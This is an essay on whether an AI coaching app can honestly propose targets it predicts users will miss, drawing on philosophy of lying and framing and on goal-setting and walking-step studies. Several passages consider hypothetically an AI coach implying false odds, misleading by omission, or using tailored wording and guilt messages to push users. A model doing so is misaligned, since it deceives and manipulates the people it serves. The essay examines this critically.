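# Can honest AI coaches set deliberately unrealistic goals?

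## Targets, forecasts and what honesty requires

An AI coach is software, now usually built on a language model, that helps a person set and pursue goals over time, such as exercising more, losing weight, managing money or studying. A large part of coaching is choosing targets, the levels of performance the person aims for. An old and respected idea in psychology is that people achieve more when they aim high. A coach that can also estimate what its user will achieve may therefore expect the user to do best with a target they will almost certainly miss. The question is whether the coach can propose such a target and remain honest.

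In an invented example, a user averages 6,000 steps a day. The coach forecasts from the user's records that a target of 7,000 would lead to an average of 7,000 in three months' time. With a target of 10,000, it forecasts an average of 7,800 and a 5% chance of reaching the target. The higher target therefore adds an expected 800 steps a day, but it also brings a 95% chance of failing by the standard the user has accepted, with an expected shortfall of 2,200 steps a day.

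The coach cannot get the same gain by setting the target at 7,800, because the forecast of 7,800 holds only for someone aiming at 10,000. Suppose that expected steps rise in a straight line as the target goes from 7,000 to 10,000. Then a target of 7,800 leads to only about 7,200 steps. Setting any target the user has a decent chance of reaching loses much of the benefit.

Here are four things the coach could say:

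- "You will reach 10,000."
- "You can reach 10,000."
- "Let's aim for 10,000."
- "Aim for 10,000; you will probably fall short, but aiming there should get you further."

All four statements give the user the same target. "You will reach 10,000" contradicts the coach's own forecast. "You can reach 10,000" and "let's aim for 10,000" don't state the odds, though a user might well infer them. Only the version that begins "aim for 10,000; you will probably fall short" includes disclosure, which means telling the user how likely they are to reach the target and why the coach set it there. Disclosure may also defeat the purpose of the high target, if people try less hard for a number they expect to miss.

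### Why it matters that the coach is software

Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford University, is an example of a current AI coach. According to the Stanford HAI article *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), its language-model agent first interviews users about their goals and what they have already tried. With their permission, it then proposes weekly workout plans, puts them in the calendar and changes them when it rains or the user feels unwell. Matthew Jörke, one of Bloom's designers, contrasts this with commercial health apps, which he thinks often treat coaching as an optimisation problem in which the app collects enough data, prescribes a plan and expects the user to follow it.

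An optimising coach is the kind most likely to set a target of 10,000 steps. If the developers tell the software to maximise steps, and it predicts that users will walk most when the target is out of reach, it will choose such a target even if nobody at the company decided to tell users anything untrue.

Human coaches also set hopeless targets, but one who exaggerates does so to only a handful of clients, whereas a rule inside an app applies to everyone who uses it. With a million users in the position of the example, the rule would leave about 950,000 of them short of their target. The AI coach also holds months of step counts, possibly from many similar people, so its 5% estimate is probably better than the user's own guess, and the user can't easily check it. The coach could use the same records to learn which wording makes a particular user try hardest.

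A company that sells coaching earns money from subscriptions and continued use, which can increase without improving the user's health. A distant target might keep people subscribed or drive them away. Either way, a user who hears "let's aim for 10,000" cannot tell from the words whether the target serves their interests or the company's.

### Two lists with the same words on them

A forecast and a target can have the same wording and still differ in what should change when they do not match the facts. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), explains it with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that says beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit, the two lists are identical. Now suppose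 that both lists say "bacon" but the man picked up pork chops instead. The detective can correct his mistake by changing "bacon" to "pork chops" on his list, but the same edit would not correct the shopper's mistake, because his list was meant to guide what he bought.

*Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (Unnsteinsson, 2023) illustrates the same contrast with the word "milk". On an inventory, it is true if there is milk in the fridge, while on a shopping list it guides someone to put milk there. A belief is like the inventory because it should match the world, and the believer should revise it if it does not. An intention is like the shopping list because the person who has it should change the world to match.

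Suppose three months pass and the user averages 7,800. If 10,000 was a forecast, it was wrong, and the coach should correct whatever produced it. If 10,000 was a target, the user fell short of it, but there is no error in the number to correct.

Searle sorts speech acts partly along these lines. Assertions, which he calls representatives, include predictions and commit the speaker to something being true. They express a belief and can normally be judged true or false. Directives express a want and try to get the hearer to do something, whether by mild suggestion or fierce insistence. They include advising, daring and challenging, all of which coaches do. Unnsteinsson points out that "that's false" makes no sense as a reply to "go home now!", and it makes no more sense as a reply to "aim for 10,000". This suggests a simple defence of the unrealistic target, which is that the coach has given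 an instruction and an instruction cannot be false. The strength of this defence depends on what else a user may reasonably take from the instruction.

Professional forecasters also distinguish forecasts from goals. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, from the online textbook publisher OTexts, defines a forecast as a prediction that is as accurate as the available information allows, and a goal as what you would like to happen. Planning means working out the actions that will make the forecast match the goal. According to the textbook, organisations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. The coach in the example does have a forecast, but it has no plan that would raise the forecast to 10,000. If the target helps at all, it helps while the forecast remains below it.

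### Lying, misleading, framing and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, that a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. By this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes the comrade is somewhere else, so he has lied, even though the comrade really is in the cemetery. Likewise, a coach that tells users "you will reach 10,000", wanting them to believe it but rating the chance at 5%, lies even to the one user in twenty who gets there.

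This definition of lying requires a statement. Commands, exhortations and questions are not statements, so on this view nobody can lie by using one. People can still deceive with them, or by keeping quiet.

Misleading is the wider category. It covers any way of causing a false belief, including true statements, omissions and implicature (what a speaker conveys without saying it). In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A coach could mislead in the same way by saying "people who started at your level have reached 10,000". If one in twenty did, the statement is accurate, but it leaves most listeners thinking that success is much more common than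 that.

Framing means choosing how to present the same facts when the choice affects how people respond. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard medical example: some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. A coach constantly faces such choices. At 7,800 steps the user is 1,800 above the starting point and 2,200 below the target, and the coach has to mention one of these first.

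Manipulation is a faulty kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. Some say that it bypasses the person's reasoning, others that it is a form of trickery, and others that it is a form of pressure. It need not involve any falsehood. A coach that sent a sad face and "you promised me 10,000" every evening could be accused of manipulation even if the user had promised exactly that.

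All of these definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and whether a language model has either is a hard question. Judging an unrealistic target doesn't require an answer to it. The software estimates what the user will do, and its developers give it an objective, such as more steps, happier users or longer subscriptions. If it estimates a 5% chance that the user will reach the target and its message implies a much higher one, either the model or the company is responsible for the mismatch.

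The terms also differ in strictness. A coach could avoid lying by giving only instructions, but many people would still not call it honest if its users had false ideas of their chances. However, a rule against every false impression might require a coach to correct hopes it did nothing to create. Much of the disagreement over unrealistic targets arises because people have different standards of honesty in mind.

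### How hard is a hard target?

An accurate target equals the coach's forecast, which is 7,000 in the example. An ambitious target is higher than the forecast, but the person still has a real chance of reaching it; 8,500 might qualify. An unrealistic target is one the coach believes the person will almost certainly miss, such as 10,000, which the person has a 5% chance of reaching. The boundary between ambitious and unrealistic is not sharp, and whether it falls at 5% or 10% makes no important difference.

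The definition refers to what the coach believes, and this matters because a badly calibrated coach that sincerely gives the user an even chance of reaching 10,000 steps is incompetent rather than dishonest. The problem of honesty arises when the coach knows the chance is lower.

Research on goals rarely uses these categories. Management scholars write about "stretch goals", which *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) describes as seemingly impossible. The paper is about organisations, and it concludes that those least able to bear the risks of such goals are the most tempted by them. Other authors use "hard", "difficult" or "challenging" for anything from a slightly demanding goal to an unrealistic one, and their measures of difficulty can't be converted into one another.

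Researchers often measure a target's difficulty by the share of people who reach it. If 10% of a group succeed, they may call the target very hard, though it may have been comfortable for the fittest members and out of reach for the rest. Another measure is the percentage increase over past performance. A target of 10,000 steps is a 67% increase for someone who walks 6,000 and a 5% increase for someone who walks 9,500. This measure doesn't give the probability of success either, since a 67% increase might be easy for someone who has just had a plaster cast removed. In other studies, experts judge how hard the target is. The coach's 5% differs from all three measures because it is the probability that one particular person will reach the target. A study in which "hard" goals worked well may have used goals that a third of the participants reached. Such a study would be evidence for ambitious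 targets but would not have tested unrealistic ones.

Making a goal harder can raise or lower performance depending on how difficulty is measured. *The Effects of Varying Goal Difficulty Operationalizations on Goal-Setting Outcomes and Processes* (Wright and colleagues, 1995) reports three studies in which participants received easy, moderately difficult or very difficult goals, expressed either as an absolute level of performance or as an improvement. Performance rose steadily as the absolute goals got harder, but with improvement goals it rose and then fell. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for several other measures of difficulty.

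This is a problem for AI coaches, because a coach that works from a user's own step history will naturally set goals as improvements on past performance, and very difficult goals stopped helping when they were set that way. Wright and colleagues traced the difference to the goals that participants set for themselves, particularly participants of high ability. People don't automatically adopt the goal they are given, so a user whose coach proposes 10,000 steps may agree but privately aim for 8,000 and walk accordingly.

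## Laboratory experiments on hard and impossible goals

The belief that people do more when they aim high rests largely on goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from experiments going back to the 1960s. Their best-known finding is that people given a specific, hard goal outperform people told only to do their best. By 1990 they had nearly 400 studies to review. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) lists some of the tasks on which the finding held, including solving anagrams, thinking up uses for an object, doing sit-ups, sewing and welding. "Do your best" is a weak instruction because people can count almost any result as their best, which is harder to do when the goal is a number.

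*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) pooled research from 1966 to 1984 and found strong support for goal-setting theory. It compared hard goals with easy ones, and specific hard goals with vague instructions or no goal. Most of the studies were published, so if journals rejected experiments in which goals had no effect, the pooled effect is too large. An AI coach choosing between targets of 10,000 and 7,000 steps also needs a different comparison, because 7,000 is neither easy nor vague.

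Locke and Latham think that goals work in four ways. A goal directs attention, so a user with a step target notices that the shop is within walking distance. It also raises effort, makes people persist for longer, and prompts them to look for a better method, such as getting off the bus two stops early. None of this obviously requires the person to reach the goal, so the theory can seem to support unrealistic targets.

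However, the theory requires that people have the ability to do the task, feedback on how they are doing, and goal commitment, meaning determination to reach the target and not to drop or lower it. An AI coach connected to a step counter can supply plenty of feedback, but ability and commitment are harder to provide. Locke and Latham expect performance to rise with difficulty until people reach the limits of their ability or lose their commitment. A target with a 95% chance of failure puts the user at risk of both. Schweitzer and colleagues also cite research in which hard goals failed to raise performance on certain complex tasks, perhaps because the goals discouraged people from experimenting.

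### What happens when people reject the goal

In 1984, Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon tested the role of commitment by giving people increasingly difficult goals. As long as people accepted the goals, harder ones led to better performance. Once people rejected them, harder goals led to worse performance. People therefore do not simply ignore a goal they have rejected, because if they did, their performance would return to its level without the goal and stay there as the goals got harder.

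People can also accept a goal halfway. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, use a formula from the management scientist Jay Forrester, in which the level a person really aims for is a weighted average:

real aim = C × assigned goal + (1 − C) × past performance

Here C is goal commitment, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the step example, a user who averages 6,000 steps and is fully committed to a target of 10,000 aims for 10,000. At half commitment the same user aims for 8,000, and at a quarter, 7,000. A user fully committed to an accurate target of 7,000 would also aim for 7,000, so if commitment to the higher target drops below a quarter, the coach would have done better to propose 7,000.

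The formula implies less harm from unrealistic targets than Erez and Zidon's result does. In the formula, a person with no commitment to a goal returns to their past performance, so a rejected goal at worst has no effect.

### Goals as reference points

The commitment condition suggests that a distant target fails because people give up on it. In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) offer a theory in which such a target can fail even when people don't give up. They draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less the further it is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). Heath and colleagues argue that a goal acts as a reference point and that both properties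 apply to it.

An invented formula shows what follows. Measure steps in thousands. Above the target, let the value of a result be the square root of the surplus. Below it, let the value be minus twice the square root of the shortfall. The doubling stands for loss aversion and the square root for diminishing sensitivity. Now take someone at 6 who is wondering whether to walk another thousand steps:

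| Target | Value at 6 | Value at 7 | Worth of the extra thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | −4 | −3.46 | 0.54 |
| 16 | −6.32 | −6 | 0.32 |

The next thousand steps are worth most when they take the person exactly to the target. For someone who already walks 6,000 steps, they are worth about a quarter as much with a target of 10,000 as with a target of 7,000, and about half as much as with a target of 6,000. On these numbers, any target above about 7,600 gives the person less reason to walk the next thousand steps than a target of 6,000 does.

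The same formula can also favour the 10,000-step target if the person considers the whole distance at once. Suppose that each extra thousand steps takes 0.6 in effort. Someone who decides a thousand steps at a time, with a target of 7,000, will stop at 8,000 because the next thousand is worth only 0.41. With a target of 10,000, this person never starts, because the first thousand is worth only 0.54. But someone who considers the whole distance will see that going from 6,000 to 10,000 steps is worth 4 and takes 2.4 in effort, and will set off. They will reach 10,000 and continue to 11,000, whereas a target of 7,000 would have taken them only to 8,000.

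So the theory predicts that a distant target will stall people who think one step ahead and may motivate people who plan, if they can reach it. The user in the example probably can't reach it. A coach could help people who think one step ahead by breaking the distance into weekly targets, but then the weekly targets would provide the motivation, and each of those could be accurate.

The formula also gives a value for how the user feels afterwards. The coach forecasts that a target of 7 leaves the user at 7, with a value of 0, and that a target of 10 leaves the user at 7.8, with a value of about −3. With the higher target, the user walks 800 more steps a day but is less satisfied. This dissatisfaction could also affect how the user feels about other goals. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, which reports four studies of academic and fitness goals, found loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity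 for each kind of goal. It also found that succeeding at one goal and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the two feelings. A coach that helps someone with both running and exam revision might therefore make a good exam result less enjoyable by setting a hopeless running target.

The calculation assumes that the user adopts the target, and it leaves out learning, habit and what the user believes about the chance of success. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve were a straight line instead of a square root, the next thousand steps would be worth 2 for any target of 7 or more, however distant. Only experiments can show how quickly a target's effect on motivation weakens with distance.

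Another open question is how a target becomes a reference point. Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations?*, models a planner and a doer who disagree about how much effort the doer should make. The planner sets goals, which affect the doer's behaviour by setting expectations about output. If an AI coach's targets work this way, an unrealistic target works by creating an expectation that the coach knows is wrong, which weakens the defence that the coach has only given an instruction. But a target might change only what the user counts as falling short, which requires no false belief.

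### A simulated airline

Gary and colleagues compared very hard goals with moderate ones. Their participants ran a simulated start-up airline based on the real airline People Express. Each quarter they decided on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and how much service to offer. An airline that grows faster than its staff loses service quality, then passengers, and can go bankrupt. Everyone began with the same resources and the simulation had no random element, so all differences in profit came from the players' decisions. They played through ten simulated years three times, and the main results come from the third round.

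In the first experiment, 134 managers on an executive MBA programme played in 50 teams of two or three. The researchers randomly gave half the teams a stretch goal of $315 million in total profit by the end of year ten, and the other half a moderate goal of $60 million. Ten teams had time for only two rounds and one made a data entry error, which left 39. In the second experiment, 59 students played alone, 30 with a stretch goal of $820 million and 29 with a moderate goal of $144 million. The students also had a goal for each year from the third onwards, and earned money for every goal they met.

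The stretch goals matched the 90th percentile of players in pilot tests who were told to do their best, and the moderate goals matched the 50th. The researchers did not tell participants how earlier players had done, so nobody with a stretch goal knew how few people had reached that level.

About 19% of participants with stretch goals reached them in the first experiment and 13% in the second, though in one passage Gary and colleagues include near misses in these figures. The table shows profits in the third round and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they varied.

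| Players and goal | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, moderate ($60m) | $113m | $120m | $113m |
| Managers, stretch ($315m) | $144m | $6m | $219m |
| Students, moderate ($144m) | $149m | $138m | $114m |
| Students, stretch ($820m) | $359m | $185m | $533m |

Gary and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the mean or the median in either experiment, and they conclude that stretch goals had no positive main effect. But failing to detect an effect on the average doesn't show that there is none. The mean was higher under stretch goals both times, and among the students it was more than double. The researchers compared means after taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of the few players who did extremely well. In dollars, the difference among the students is a little over twice its standard error, based on the published means and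 standard deviations. That would often count as modest evidence of a benefit, although the calculation is unreliable for samples this small and skewed.

Profits varied significantly more under stretch goals than under moderate goals in both experiments. Stretch goals produced many low profits and a few enormous ones, a skew that did not appear under moderate goals. Among students with stretch goals, the top fifth earned nearly eight times as much on average as the rest. Gary and colleagues also divided the mean profit by the standard deviation to get a risk-adjusted measure of performance, known as the Sharpe ratio. For the managers, it was 0.66 under stretch goals and 1.00 under moderate goals, which was not a significant difference. For the students, it was 0.67 under stretch goals and 1.31 under moderate goals, and the difference was significant.

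This matters for any coach that maximises an average. A developer who looked only at mean profit could find the student results mildly encouraging, while the typical team of managers with a stretch goal made almost nothing. Gary and colleagues also say that the case for stretch goals in the business literature relies on famous companies chosen because they had succeeded. They compare this to reporting only the top 20% of their own players. Success stories from users who hit 10,000 steps would have the same flaw.

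In the second experiment, the students' commitment to the goal was about the same in both groups before the first round, at 5.4 for stretch goals and 5.8 for moderate ones on a ten-point scale. By the start of the third round, it had fallen to 4.0 in the stretch group and was 6.1 in the moderate group. Students who had missed the goal by more lost more commitment. The stretch group had also become more willing to take risks, scoring 6.2 against the moderate group's 4.4. Its members made more changes of over 30% to their decisions from one quarter to the next, but about as many small adjustments as the moderate group.

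By Forrester's formula, students with the stretch goal were aiming for $438 million by the third round, 47% below what the researchers had asked for. That was still almost four times the $117 million that the moderate group was aiming for. So the stretch goal did raise students' aims, but the typical student didn't earn significantly more. Gary and colleagues partly attribute this to large, untested changes of strategy, which can leave a company worse off and tempt its managers to change strategy again. Students whose companies were close to bankruptcy then stopped looking for better strategies and concentrated on surviving.

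How far this applies to a coach depends on the task. Walking more is simple, and a user who falls behind has few ways to gamble. Managing money is more like running the airline. Someone far behind an unrealistic savings target might reasonably conclude that ordinary saving will never get them there and turn to speculative investments.

### Failing first or succeeding first

The students' loss of commitment suggests that the order of goals may matter, since a person who has just failed is less determined on the next attempt. Fan, Gómez-Miñambres and Smithers (2019) tested this in *Make It Too Difficult and I'll Give-Up*. In a practice round and four further rounds of five minutes each, 112 students added up sets of five two-digit numbers in their heads. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer, whether or not they met a goal. A control group of 30 had no goals. The other 82 chose their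 own goals in the first and third rounds after practice and were given goals in the second and fourth. Half of them were given a goal of 10 correct answers and later one of 14, and the rest got these goals in reverse order. Ten was the median score without goals, and 14 was the level of the top fifth.

The students who received the easier goal first averaged 12.0 correct answers over the four rounds, significantly more than the 11.0 of those who began with the harder one. The control group averaged 10.7, which was not significantly different from the hard-first group's average. Most students missed the hard goal, but 22% met it when it came first and 34% when it came last.

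The third round is the most informative because everyone with goals chose their own. Both groups chose almost the same number, about 12. The students who had just faced the easy goal solved 12.4 and met their own goal 66% of the time, while those who had just faced the hard one solved 11.0 and met theirs 32% of the time. Fan and colleagues had built a model in which failure destroys commitment to the next goal, so that people aim lower and do less. The students who had faced the hard goal did less, though the difference was just short of conventional significance, and they did not aim lower. A user who has failed at an unrealistic target may therefore keep setting ambitious targets but stop acting on them, and a coach that tracks only the targets its users choose will miss this.

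Fan and colleagues' round-by-round figures give little support to their further conclusion that high goals led to more correct answers than low ones. The simplest comparison is the second round, when each group received its first assigned goal. Students with a goal of 14 averaged 11.3 correct answers, and those with a goal of 10 averaged 12.1. When the group that started with the easier goal later moved up to 14, its average was 12.3, hardly different from the round before.

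The easy-first group's advantage may not come entirely from starting with success, because the group was already slightly ahead in the first round, before anyone had received an assigned goal. Students who met their assigned goal were about twice as likely to meet their own goal in the next round, but students who were good at addition would be more likely to do both. Fan and colleagues controlled for scores on a five-question maths test, which can remove only part of this problem.

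### Cheating under high goals

People who miss a goal can also falsely report that they reached it. In each of seven rounds, Schweitzer and colleagues gave 154 undergraduates seven letters and one minute to make words from them. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, the 90th percentile among 70 pilot participants, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported anonymously whether they had reached nine words in each round. Each student's last set of letters was different, which let the researchers match reports to worksheets without knowing whose they were.

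Most students never cheated, but 10.5% of the do-your-best group overstated their performance at least once, compared with 22.7% of students with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid one. The difference between paid and unpaid goals was not significant, so a goal alone seems to have been enough to tempt people. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and students with goals overstated more often.

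The lies clustered around near misses. When students had found eight valid words, they falsely claimed nine in 15% of cases in the do-your-best group, 34% with the unpaid goal and 48% with the paid one. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a narrow failure harder to admit. If so, users might make more false reports when they narrowly miss an ambitious target than when they miss an unrealistic one by 2,200 steps. Steps recorded by a counter are hard to misreport, but people report their own meals, study hours and cash spending. False entries would also corrupt the records an AI coach uses to make its forecasts.

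This experiment described a hard goal as realistic, which is close to the problem facing the coach. The instructions called nine words "difficult, but realistic" and added that "many students" had managed it in earlier studies. Yet the researchers had chosen the number because only about the top tenth of pilot participants reached it, and students without a goal reached it in 12% of rounds. The description did little to raise output. Students with the unpaid goal found 5.8 valid words per round and those with the paid goal found 6.2, against 5.5 for those told to do their best, and the differences were not statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this to the one-minute limit, which gave people no chance to benefit from persisting longer.

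An AI coach, though, sets targets repeatedly. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) studied what happens over several rounds of goals. The 159 participants, a figure from Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, were undergraduates. According to Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, the students did five rounds of problems with goals that stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell, or with an instruction to do their best. They earned $1 for each goal they reported meeting, and coded worksheets again revealed the false reports.

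Students cheated significantly more than the others if their goals were always high or started high and then fell. They also reported more depletion, the feeling of having used up their capacity for self-control. Welsh and Ordóñez argue that depletion links high goals to cheating, and that the link grows stronger as high goals accumulate. The cheating is better established than this explanation. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard depletion experiment in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. The students may have cheated because they were tired, or because they were losing money on goals they couldn't meet and had come to resent those goals.

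Both this experiment and Fan and colleagues' are evidence against starting with the hardest target, and in both, the damage continued after the goals became easier. An AI coach that started at 10,000 and dropped to 8,000 after a bad month might not get back the effort or candour it would have had by starting at 7,000 and moving up.

A coach could also set a different kind of goal. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compared outcome goals, which name a result, with learning goals, which ask people to work out how to do something. In laboratory and field studies, learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, and outcome goals did more harm when they were harder. A learning goal for the walker might be to find three errands that don't need the car. This goal doesn't include a step count, so the coach doesn't have to hide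 the walker's chances of reaching one.

### From the laboratory to a coach

These experiments assigned goals at random, so the goals themselves must have caused the systematic differences between groups. An app that compared users who chose high targets with users who chose low ones could not establish this. But none of the experimental targets was as unlikely to be reached as the coach's. The hardest goals were within reach of roughly 13% to 34% of the people or attempts, so any conclusion about goals with a 5% chance of success assumes that the trend continues.

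A high target could work better or worse over three months than in the laboratory. Persistence is one of the main ways goals are supposed to work, and one-minute rounds leave little room for it, so the experiment may understate what a high target can do over a longer period. But over three months the user can also fall short on any of about ninety days, and commitment among the airline students dropped after only two failed rounds.

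The participants had little reason to care about anagrams or the profits of an imaginary airline, and the researchers often paid them to try. People who download a coaching app usually want to become fitter or save money, so they may stick with a hard target for longer. But the same motivation could make an assigned target unnecessary. Shapira (1989), in *Task choice and assigned goals as determinants of task motivation and performance*, proposed that goals can harm the performance of people who are motivated by the task itself and would otherwise choose the difficulty that suits them best. Schweitzer and colleagues likewise warn that they studied only assigned goals, and that people might behave differently with goals of their own. A coach's proposal falls between the two, because the user can negotiate it or replace it without telling the coach.

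The biggest difference may be that laboratory participants stay until the end. A student who no longer believes an $820 million target is reachable still plays the third round, and the researchers still record the profit from it. A discouraged user can delete the app, and the coach then loses any influence over how much that person walks.

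## Trials of ambitious goals in exercise and weight loss

Walking is a good way to test high targets outside the laboratory, because pedometers count steps throughout the day and researchers can track people for months. The usual high target, 10,000 steps a day, began as marketing. *The Challenge of Measuring Exercise* (2025) reports that the Japanese company Yamasa launched a pedometer around 1965, shortly after the Tokyo Olympics, and called it Manpo-Kei, or "10,000 steps meter". The American Heart Association later based its recommendation on the campaign. Recent research suggests that lower counts bring much of the benefit. Walking 8,000 to 9,000 steps a day may protect against diseases such as hypertension and diabetes, and roughly 4,000 may already lower mortality. *Every 1,000 steps matter* reports that Japan's official guide now recommends 8,000 for adults. So a coach that proposes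 10,000 steps can't honestly say that good health requires that many.

Reviews of walking programmes seem to favour high step goals. *How many steps/day are enough?* (2011) puts the typical gain at 2,000 to 2,500 steps a day, with the largest increases in programmes that used a 10,000-step goal. But nobody had systematically compared higher and lower goals, and programmes with different goals also differ in their participants, advice and length. The reported gains are also probably too large. *The effects of step-count monitoring interventions on physical activity* (2020) points out that a well-known earlier review, which found an increase of 2,491 steps a day, drew on trials with at most 51 participants each, and that half of these trials were in people with serious chronic diseases.

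### Asking people to double their steps

*Goals and Social Comparisons Promote Walking Behavior* (Chapman, Colby and colleagues, 2016) came close to testing an unrealistic target directly. For a week, 148 university staff wore sealed pedometers, which recorded their normal walking without showing them the count. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a daily goal 10%, 50% or 100% above that baseline and asked them to get as close to it as they could for two weeks.

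People with the doubled goal walked 1,358 more steps a day than people with the 50% goal. Those with the 50% goal walked 554 more than those with the 10% goal, but this difference was not statistically significant. People with the doubled goal walked the most even though 40% of them never reached it, compared with 16% of those with the 50% goal and 4% of those with the 10% goal. If goals work as reference points, a goal that distant should motivate people less. Chapman and colleagues found no sign of this, though they say it might appear with even higher goals.

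This trial is the best evidence in favor of a coach proposing 10,000 steps to someone who walks 6,000. However, the participants had volunteered for a study about walking more, and most knew other people taking part. Sixty percent of those with the doubled goal reached it at least once. Higher goals also helped mainly people who had met their goal the day before. After people missed their goal, the doubled goal was not much more motivating than the 50% goal. This comparison isn't randomized, since anyone who can double their steps is unusual, but it is a bad sign for a user who will miss their goal on most days.

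Chapman and colleagues also kept the participants from knowing how hard their goals were. The researchers didn't tell them their baseline average or how the goal was calculated, and erased the pedometers' memory before handing them back. By contrast, people who use an AI coach can usually scroll back through months of step counts.

Anson and Madras (2016), in *Do low step count goals inhibit walking behavior*, ran a longer, 56-day comparison at a small university in Pennsylvania. In the first half, people with a goal of 10,000 steps a day logged about 9,000, and people with a goal of 5,000 logged about 7,500. Some participants then switched goals. Those who moved up to 10,000 went from 7,900 steps a day to 9,500, and those who moved down to 5,000 went from 9,700 to 9,000. Anson and Madras conclude that people with high goals walk more even if they miss those goals.

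The trial is weak, though. Only 53 of the 94 people finished it, and it scores 2 out of 10 for quality in PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials. Its goals also don't match the coach's choice. People given a goal of 5,000 steps walked 7,500, so that goal was very easy for them, and the 10,000 goal was only about a tenth more than the people aiming for it walked. The same doubt applies to a 12-week trial with 180 women described in *Walking Cadence to Exercise at Moderate Intensity for Adults*. Women assigned 10,000 steps spent more time in moderate to vigorous activity than women who chose their own goals, but we can't tell from this whether 10,000 was out of reach for them.

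### How an adaptive goal works

The main alternative to a fixed target is an adaptive goal, which software recalculates regularly from the person's own recent performance. Most of the walking trials use a percentile algorithm, which works like this:

1. Take the person's step counts for the last nine days.
2. Rank them from lowest to highest.
3. Use a set percentile, usually the 60th, as the next day's target.

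*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone whose ranked counts are 1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, 5,890, 6,402, 7,301 and 10,103. Sixty percent of nine is 5.4, which rounds up to six, so the target is the sixth count, 5,890. The software rounds this up to 5,900.

The next day's count then replaces the oldest one. If the oldest was 1,250 and the person now walks 6,500 steps, the sixth number becomes 6,402 and the target rises to 6,425. If the oldest was instead 10,103 and the person is ill and walks only 3,000 steps, the target falls to 5,575.

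A target of 5,900 is above this person's nine-day average of about 5,150 but well within what they have just shown they can do. People should meet a target set at the 60th percentile on about 40% of days. The target is therefore ambitious but realistic, and the coach would have no reason to hide the odds.

The reasoning behind it comes from research on animal and human learning, where "shaping" means rewarding small steps towards a distant behaviour. In *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial*, Hurley, Hollingshead and colleagues (2015) argue that a fixed goal of 10,000 steps may be well beyond a person's current abilities and doesn't adjust for illness, work or the weather.

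### Adaptive goals against a fixed 10,000

Adams, Sallis and colleagues (2013), in *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults*, tested the algorithm on 20 inactive adults for six months. Ten had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps on at least five days a week, and ten had a new adaptive goal every day. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, the fixed-goal group gained 1,598 steps a day and the adaptive group gained 2,728.

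Much of that gap may have causes other than the goals. People in the adaptive group heard from the researchers every day, and received praise and a dollar's worth of points each time they met a goal. People in the fixed-goal group got a monthly reminder of their goal and a monthly payment for uploading their data, however much they had walked. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the goals from those of the rewards. With ten people in each group, a few unusual participants could also have changed the result.

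In the individual records, one participant with the fixed goal looks much like the user in the 10,000-step example. This person averaged 8,078 steps a day but still reached 10,000 on 28% of days, because daily counts vary so much. Another averaged 4,202 and reached 10,000 on 3% of days. So if the app scores each day separately, a target that someone will almost certainly miss as a three-month average can still bring regular successes, though it brings almost none for a less active person.

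WalkIT, the 2017 trial, varied goals and rewards independently over 110 days. It divided 96 overweight, insufficiently active participants into four groups. Two groups had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day and two had adaptive goals. One group of each kind earned praise and a dollar whenever they met a daily goal, and the other received monthly payments for taking part. The table shows average daily steps for each kind of goal. The day 110 figures are calculated from the published starting levels and rates of decline, and the difference between them matches the gap of about 1,030 steps that Adams and colleagues report.

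| Goal | Before the programme | At the start | Lost per day | Day 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10,000 | 7,206 | 9,836 | 18.3 | about 7,820 |
| Adaptive | 7,546 | 9,695 | 7.7 | about 8,850 |

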